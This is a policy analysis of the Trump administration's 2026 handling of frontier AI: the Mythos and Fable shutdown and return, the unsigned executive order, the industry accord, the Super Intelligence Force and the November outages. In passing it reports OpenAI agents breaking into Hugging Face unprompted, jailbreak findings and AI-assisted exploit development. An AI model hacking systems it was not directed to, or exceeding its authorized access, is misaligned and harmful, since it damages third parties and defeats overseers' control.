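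Soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. When Amodei called Lutnick to point out that the company would have to take both models offline for everyone, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios. The government had no law for recalling an AI model, so it used one written for exports. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

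Both models were offline by 10 p.m. A finding by one company's researchers had led to the shutdown of another company's product in little more than a day. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while officials say the company failed to "honor" the June order. The order's review process didn't exist yet when Fable came out.

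### How the models came back

Bringing the models back took nearly three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, so it made further changes. The heads of various agencies then approved them one after another, and the models returned on July 1.

Government testers had much more influence at this stage than in April, because their objections delayed the return of a product worth a great deal of money. But this account comes from a single US official, and neither agency has published its results. The standard Anthropic had to meet is also unclear. Many security experts say that every current model is vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak, so "fixed" must have meant something less than immune to all of them.

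Some officials may have wanted deference as well as a fix. Before the talks, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The US official who described the models' return said Anthropic had eventually understood it needed to be on the government's side.

### Why the officials changed their minds

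The evidence supporting the officials' alarm about Mythos is stronger now than it was at the time. Using Mythos, Mozilla's developers fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to a summary of their post that Zvi quotes. The security company XBOW found the model extremely powerful at examining source code, but less good at confirming that an attack would work and prone to overstating the importance of its findings. In May the British institute published stronger results for a newer version. Bessent was probably right about the model, but he had to take a lot on trust, because none of this could have influenced him when he met the bankers on April 7.

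The threat to banks explains why Bessent took the lead. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped trigger his concern, because banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. A Treasury secretary would worry about such an outage whatever he thought about superintelligence. The Bank of Canada and the Bank of England also arranged meetings with financial firms, but they were reacting largely to the same announcement, so their concern adds little evidence about Mythos itself.

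Anthropic's restraint probably made officials more willing to believe the company. Graham's statement about computing power suggests that Anthropic lost sales by holding Mythos back, although he works for the company. The best evidence that the restraint persuaded officials is their anger when Anthropic released Fable. One administration official told Axios that "some of us said it was time to give them a chance," then added, "They screwed us."

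Withholding the model also benefited Anthropic, which makes the decision weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Ten days after the company announced a model it said was too dangerous to sell, Amodei was in the West Wing, and the White House was soon looking for a way around the Pentagon's blacklist. A company with a less dangerous model might have tried the same approach to get those benefits.

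The wish to control access explains the government's later behavior better than its behavior in April. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's two sources, who said that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls participation voluntary, but after the June ban a person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Officials had little reason to fight over access to Mythos until they believed it was powerful, so for most of them the wish for control probably came after the change of mind.

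Influence is easier to establish in this case than in those of *AI 2027* or Nvidia's chip sales. Vance and Bessent moved away from their administration's position after hearing about Mythos from Anthropic, a company the president had banned, and they did so against the wishes of many of the administration's allies in the industry. The Journal, CNBC and Bloomberg separately reported their concern. No disaster involving Mythos had forced them to act. Anthropic's information probably changed their minds, though outsiders can't separate the effect of its private briefings from that of its public announcement or the banks' fears.

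The change was also fairly narrow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary, said that "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment". In October Bessent criticized AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He had come to believe that AI could help someone break into a bank, a much narrower concern than Amodei's warnings.

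### Sacks's objection

David Sacks accepted part of Anthropic's case from the start. In April he said on his podcast that people should always ask whether a warning from Anthropic was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but that this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that write better code will also find more flaws in it.

A few weeks later, he objected that people were "treating this like some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do" and uses the new tools to strengthen digital defenses. He told the Washington Post that the intelligence agencies' supporters were using the issue to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

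Some of Sacks's argument has held up well. Mozilla's repairs are the kind of defensive work he had in mind. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who worries about AI risk much more than Sacks does, lowered his estimate of the damage Mythos would have caused if Anthropic had released it publicly, because defenders would have gone into emergency mode. Sacks was also right that officials would use the scare to gain lasting powers, as their control over partner lists in July suggests.

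But his reassurance depended on everyone behaving responsibly, and not everyone did. Unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its release. Google reported that an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The lack of a catastrophe in the spring is also weak evidence for his view, because Anthropic had withheld the model from most people who might have caused one.

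In June Sacks defended the ban, the harshest of the government's measures. He wrote that Amodei had refused to fix a serious problem and that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about overreaction, because the government had acted on a day-old finding that many security experts considered minor. But Sacks was still advising the president who had ordered the ban, so his public defense may not reflect what he thought of the evidence.

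## The contest over the president's view, May to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, Scott Bessent, Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross all wanted the government to examine frontier models more closely. Trump could have ordered most of what they wanted. Between June and December he signed a voluntary review and a voluntary accord and set up a task force, but he rejected new standing rules for the industry.

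### The order Trump didn't sign

White House staff spent months on an executive order about frontier models and consulted a range of executives. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who was in charge of what, and the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to do the testing. Trump's trip to Beijing in May delayed the order further, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

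The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a draft that Axios obtained. The draft would have set up pre-release safety evaluations, given CAISI a formal mandate and required the developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government.

On May 21 Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Wiles told others that David Sacks had talked Trump out of signing in a late call, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report that relies heavily on unnamed sources. She and Bessent were caught off guard, and at their urging Trump signed a slimmer version 12 days later.

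This is strong evidence of influence by the standards of this White House. The ceremony was already scheduled, so Trump had presumably agreed to sign, and no known incident or vote explains why he changed his mind that day. His stated reason also matches what Sacks had argued for years. But the story of the call comes from Wiles, through people she talked to. She had just lost, and may have found it easier to believe that a rival had swayed the president than that he had never been persuaded. Sacks also wasn't the only opponent, since Silicon Valley's allies inside the administration had been arguing that the draft copied Biden's AI order.

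Sacks probably wasn't responsible for every difference between the two versions. The signed order leaves out CAISI, perhaps more because the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests than because anyone wanted fewer of them.

The two sides were also closer than the quarrel suggests, since neither wanted a licensing agency. When Kevin Hassett compared the planned reviews to drug approval in early May, Wiles and Sacks both played down the comparison, Axios reported. Sacks told Fox Business that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months. He concluded that the country should harden its systems at once. That is a good argument for patching software, but it doesn't count against reviewing American models, because defenders would learn from a review what later Chinese models might be able to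 do.

### Who speaks to Trump

| Person | Position in 2026 | Route to the president | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | More scrutiny of models | Daily contact as chief of staff, until November | Blame if the policy proved unpopular |
| Scott Bessent | More scrutiny, above all to protect banks | Cabinet member | Responsibility for a financial crisis |
| Sean Cairncross | More scrutiny | White House staff, until November | More authority for his office |
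| David Sacks | Existing laws are largely enough | Calls, as an outside adviser | His firm's AI investments |
| Jensen Huang | Light regulation | Calls, trips and public events | Sales of Nvidia's chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Light regulation | Direct conversations | Meta's models and its rivals' power |
| Elon Musk | For a coordinated slowdown, against an industry regulator | Direct conversations | His own AI company, xAI |
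| Sam Altman | Federal rules and a slower pace | Fundraisers with Trump, calls with aides | Rules that OpenAI could afford more easily than smaller rivals |
| Dario Amodei | Federal rules and a slower pace | Mostly aides | The same, for Anthropic |

The officials who wanted more scrutiny had access. Ya Libnan's *Trump replaces Wiles, with far-right pro-Israel Stephen Miller* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, describes Wiles as often the last person Trump consulted before a major decision. After the May dispute, she, Bessent and others met almost daily to discuss AI, and White House officials held regular calls with Altman and with Anthropic executives. Most of their opponents had no government job but could reach Trump by phone.

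Opponents of new oversight also had the easier task. A plan takes several agencies weeks of work, and one successful call can stop it at any point before the president signs it. Some officials complained to AI companies that they couldn't build a consensus while the industry was divided and its chief executives kept going straight to Trump.

The callers also mostly told Trump what he already thought. He wanted to stay ahead of China, lift the economy and build data centers, and his own aides had little success convincing him that AI had significant downsides, according to the Journal's sources. It is therefore quite possible that Sacks changed Trump's decision in May without changing any of his beliefs.

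Using AI doesn't seem to have worried Trump. A senior official told the Journal that Trump was "interested" in AI but "doesn't use it all the time", and the hours he spent with Grok in December 2025 had left him impressed.

Donations don't explain the result well, because both sides gave. Huang has donated toward Trump's White House ballroom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Trump and his affiliated organizations, but OpenAI still lost the argument over an industry regulator that summer. Public opinion explains the result even less well. Most Americans opposed data centers in their own communities, and Trump's outside advisers warned that he could look out of touch, but he kept defending the data centers.

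### Sacks's holdings and his case for existing law

Sacks began as a special government employee, a temporary status that lets outside experts keep private business interests. The Office of Government Ethics made his venture firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The firm's multibillion-dollar portfolio includes many AI startups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some administration officials distrusted him enough to privately research his businesses for ways he could profit by blocking regulation.

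White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the administration was "committed to unleashing American innovation", to safe deployment and to national security. She didn't address the holdings. Nobody has published evidence that Sacks gave particular advice in order to make money, and he held the same views before he joined the government. Officials who hear him call a rule unnecessary should still treat that as advice from an investor.

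He argues that laws on product liability and fraud already cover most of the problem. "It is the responsibility of these companies to maintain control of their products," he said at a Politico event in September. He told ministers from the G20 group of large economies that a "thicket of laws" applied to AI, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026).

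Few officials in Washington can evaluate a frontier model. Liability has an advantage there because it gives a company that has to pay for damage a reason to look for flaws itself, even if no one in government understands them. Liability works well when the victim knows who caused the harm and the company can pay, as at Hugging Face. It works much less well if a stranger uses a model to break into a bank, or if the damage exceeds the company's assets.

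KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR report, describes Sacks as backing Altman and Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown. Sacks wrote that the companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", which explains the apparent conflict with the Journal's account. He was telling them to slow down by themselves if they were so worried. That is a fair challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown, though a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

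Vice President JD Vance did not fit neatly on either side. He worried about attacks on water and power utilities, but in September he told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" to have AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. By then he had listened to these companies for months, and he seems to have believed their warnings about hacking but doubted their motives for wanting regulation.

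### A regulator the industry would pay for

Over the summer Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of its parent company, proposed a compromise to White House officials in which AI companies would fund a body to set standards and try to prevent harm. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by brokerage firms that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

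Many executives liked the idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed it, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relays the Journal's reporting. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk didn't back it, asking who would choose the people running it and fearing it would concentrate power in the three companies that supported it.

The fear was reasonable, because a body that depends on its members for money and expertise tends to listen to the largest ones, and its standards could easily become a list of what Google and OpenAI already do. That was a reason to argue about board seats and voting rules, but the three executives went further and told Trump that they preferred the administration's current light touch, which was also the best arrangement for their own companies.

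Hassabis had taken the plan to the staff, but its three opponents each took their objections to Trump in a separate conversation. No supporter of the plan had a chance to answer them in front of him. Trump declined to go ahead, which again frustrated the officials who had worked on the idea.

The administration would also have had trouble explaining the new body abroad. A White House official told Reuters in early September, the week of the G20 meeting, that the United States would press other countries not to set up new organizations to oversee AI. Officials were still debating the plan at the time. Trump may have rejected it partly because it contradicted this position, or because he disliked regulators, rather than because three executives asked him to, though the Journal's sources credit the executives.

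### How Trump received Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, when conditions were very favorable. Several senior officials were already worried, and he could point to the Hugging Face attack as a recent example. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) notes that his competitors Altman and Musk also supported a coordinated slowdown. Musk's support was more surprising than Altman's because he had just helped block a regulator that Anthropic wanted.

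Trump rejected the warnings within two days. He blamed them on extremely negative forces, according to 444, a Hungarian news site. On September 14, he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He also said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

A few hours later Trump called Huang, who was on stage with Sacks in Los Angeles at an event run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that robots and AI would not be taking over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*.

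Nothing suggests that Trump had read the essay. Its most urgent claim was that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over computers across the internet. An official could believe that and still find the idea of a robot takeover absurd. Trump dismissed the robot takeover, which is more extreme and easier to ridicule, but did not address the claim about AI agents.

Huang was more careful than the president. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science", but he praised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had warned about Anthropic's pace, for having "great courage". He also thought a company should pause or slow down if it felt out of control. The week before, he had suggested that alarm about cyberattacks was good for companies that sell security: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". Some of those companies surely do profit from alarm, but Nvidia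 has a much larger financial interest in people staying calm.

The essay may even have annoyed some of the officials most open to it. White House staff told the Journal they were frustrated by mixed messages from AI executives, and gave the call for a coordinated slowdown as an example. For months some companies had told them that regulation would hurt the industry, and now others wanted the government to help slow it down.

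### The accord of September 29

Two weeks later Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted the leading AI executives for lunch at the White House, where Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and Brockman signed an accord for their companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, so readers can compare it with what Amodei had asked for.

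| Amodei's proposal, September 12 | The accord, September 29 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the ongoing access of an employee | An independent external auditor or evaluator, plus an internal team and a committee of the board |
| Shared safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress | Meetings to establish standards and best practices, with no limit on the rate |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments where anyone can verify them | Not among the four steps |

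The first row shows some overlap, though auditing is a familiar idea and the accord doesn't promise auditors the same access as an employee. 444 points out that the companies can more or less choose their own auditors and oversight committees. Zuckerberg, one of the men who had stopped the regulator, played a prominent part in drafting the accord that replaced it, according to Infobae. Amodei's essay may have helped bring about the meeting, but the result was much closer to what his opponents wanted.

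Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. The accord also leaves open later legislation, with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps", so a future Congress could start from the companies' own text.

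The signers were less united than they looked. In a smaller session in the Roosevelt Room after the lunch, Huang challenged Amodei's public statements about what AI could do. Amodei defended being open about the risks, particularly around cyberattacks and jobs. This is the only reported time the two men argued face to face in the White House, and it is unclear whether Trump was there.

Amodei had good reasons to sign a document that gave him so little. Anthropic was trying to repair its relations with the government while preparing to go public, reportedly at a valuation of about $2 trillion. He told reporters that day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

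### What the summer's incidents changed

Officials may have been reacting more to incidents than to anything an executive or essayist told them. The Journal reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fueled fears inside the White House of out-of-control models. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had already been pushing for more scrutiny since the spring. They had feared that human attackers would use Mythos, and the break-in seems to have shifted their worry to agents that attack without being told to, as OpenAI's did.

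The accord reflects this change. In its first step, companies commit to making sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The July attack is the most obvious source of that promise, but the companies helped write it, and Amodei's essay described the same danger. After the spring, officials also began discussing biological weapons and sometimes brought in the health department, which the attack does not explain well.

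The incidents had less visible effect on Trump. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its head, Jay Clayton, had already told CNBC that pausing development was not "a good strategy", because other countries would carry on. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). At his Senate hearing he had called AI both an enormous opportunity and a threat.

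The force's charter is more cautious than the announcement. The group must review AI risks and the ways the government learns about hacks and breaches, and recommend improvements within 120 days, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. The recommendations on responding to incidents have to rely on existing powers, so the group doesn't have to design a new law. Clayton does know one model for such a law, FINRA, well, because he spent more than three years as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it.

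The group's name follows Trump's order that federal communications say "super intelligence". In a statement, the White House justified the change by arguing that current systems "far exceed" what people imagined when they coined the older term. Writers such as Aschenbrenner use the word for a future technology, mostly to warn about it. Trump calls the warnings a hoax and applies the word to every chatbot, which soon caused confusion.

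### The outages of November

Over six days in November, a series of American computer systems failed.

| System | Date | The operator's explanation | Does a hurried security fix fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email and Teams | November 12 | A software bug introduced in July, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | Not obviously |
| Air traffic control | November 13 | A flood of data that destabilized old equipment | Partly, since officials mentioned a new router |
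| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug | Yes, since an FBI official blamed a release from that morning or afternoon |
| The NSA's classified internal network | November 17 | Scheduled maintenance | Possibly |

Apple and the Marriott hotel chain also had outages that week. Clayton blamed institutions that were patching old and vulnerable systems, and said the cause was not a cyberattack or coordinated action by another country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Bank executives and NSA sources gave Congress a similar explanation, saying that AI models were finding so many flaws that everyone was installing fixes at once, according to Washington Sun reporting relayed in Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026). That makes AI an indirect cause at most. The explanation is plausible, but it suits the people giving it, because an outage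 caused by security fixes makes them look better than one caused by neglect.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, caused more alarm than he probably intended when he told Fox News on November 16, "I believe that it's the SI," meaning super intelligence. His source was a contact in the technology industry, whom he wouldn't name except to say that it wasn't Musk. The contact thought that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm older systems. Mullin also said he was 98 percent certain that there had been no cyberattack.

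A Cabinet secretary who oversees a cybersecurity agency had gone on national television with a theory from a private conversation. Nobody could check it without knowing who the contact was or what he had seen. The new term "the SI" made the problem worse because it sounds like a single rogue machine. Fortune ran a headline that the White House was starting to admit rogue AI was attacking bank accounts, but the article, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the...* (Lichtenberg, 2026), reports that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase all gave other explanations.

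Some experts suspected a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a single agent was behind the failures but couldn't rule it out. Neither said how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, which one would need to know to judge whether the failures were a coincidence.

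Trump told reporters, "It's fine." He later called the outages "individual events" and told Americans to relax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. He may have been right that there was no attack, but his intelligence director had described a shared cause. If hurried patching caused the outages, more were likely, because the models were still finding flaws.

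Others in Washington reacted more strongly. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, demanded an immediate briefing for Congress. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton that defenses were "not keeping pace" with AI's ability to find weaknesses. They also mentioned rogue AI disrupting banking services. If they meant the Chase outage, they went well beyond what the bank or the FBI had said.

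VandeHei and Allen (2026) interviewed more than 50 leaders in government and business that month for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, and all of them expected constant and increasingly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The Super Intelligence Force was already dealing with near-daily reports of possible breaches. Many of the people interviewed sell AI or protection against it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, which would lose money if it were wrong. It reported managing its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within a year.

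### Who was left by December

The outages also led to Cairncross's departure. On November 19 the White House announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. "I didn't think that person was good enough," Trump said. A person close to Cairncross insisted to Politico that he had resigned, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*. Davies had run cybersecurity for large companies, whereas Cairncross came from the Republican National Committee. Although Trump was telling everyone to relax, replacing Cairncross was a practical response to the danger.

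But Stephen Miller had begun the search for a successor before the first outage, almost as soon as he became chief of staff on November 9. He had replaced Wiles, whom Trump blamed for the midterm losses. Neither departure seems to have been a punishment for wanting more oversight of AI, but of the three officials who had pushed hardest for it, only Bessent remained in his job. Miller is best known for his work on immigration, and his effect on AI policy isn't yet clear.

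Huang nearly disappeared from Trump's circle the same month. He resigned from Nvidia after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her, and the Chinese government denied that she was a spy. On November 17, Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to take him back.

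Trump then campaigned for Huang's return, making the case at a press conference on November 20 and sending members of his administration to lobby the board over the weekend, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The board voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate Huang. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them," and said it had become much easier once the share price fell. Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into the board meeting, but he didn't confirm this.

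Trump's stated reasons were about the economy and China. He called Huang a "national treasure" and said China would have given him whatever he wanted, according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. Trump sees the leaders of AI companies as national assets and the danger as losing them. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Newt Gingrich, a close Trump ally, voiced security concerns after the reinstatement. Trump had also just lost an election in which AI was an issue. Mint describes his second term as increasingly a bet that what is good for AI companies is good for America.

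The affair shows how much Trump would give up to keep Huang, but not that Huang shaped his opinions. The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* reports that Huang had already won back the right to sell one chip in China within days of an Oval Office meeting in July 2025. There is no public evidence that the relationship with Alice Huang affected his advice, and Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want chip sales in China anyway. When he returned, Nvidia was still investigating the matter, and the Justice Department was still investigating chip smuggling at the company where she had worked.

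On December 3 members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls, all by December 31, 2026, according to CNA. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and said they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Clayton's report is due a day after the standards, so the companies are due to write the first rules for their own models before the government finishes deciding what its role should be.
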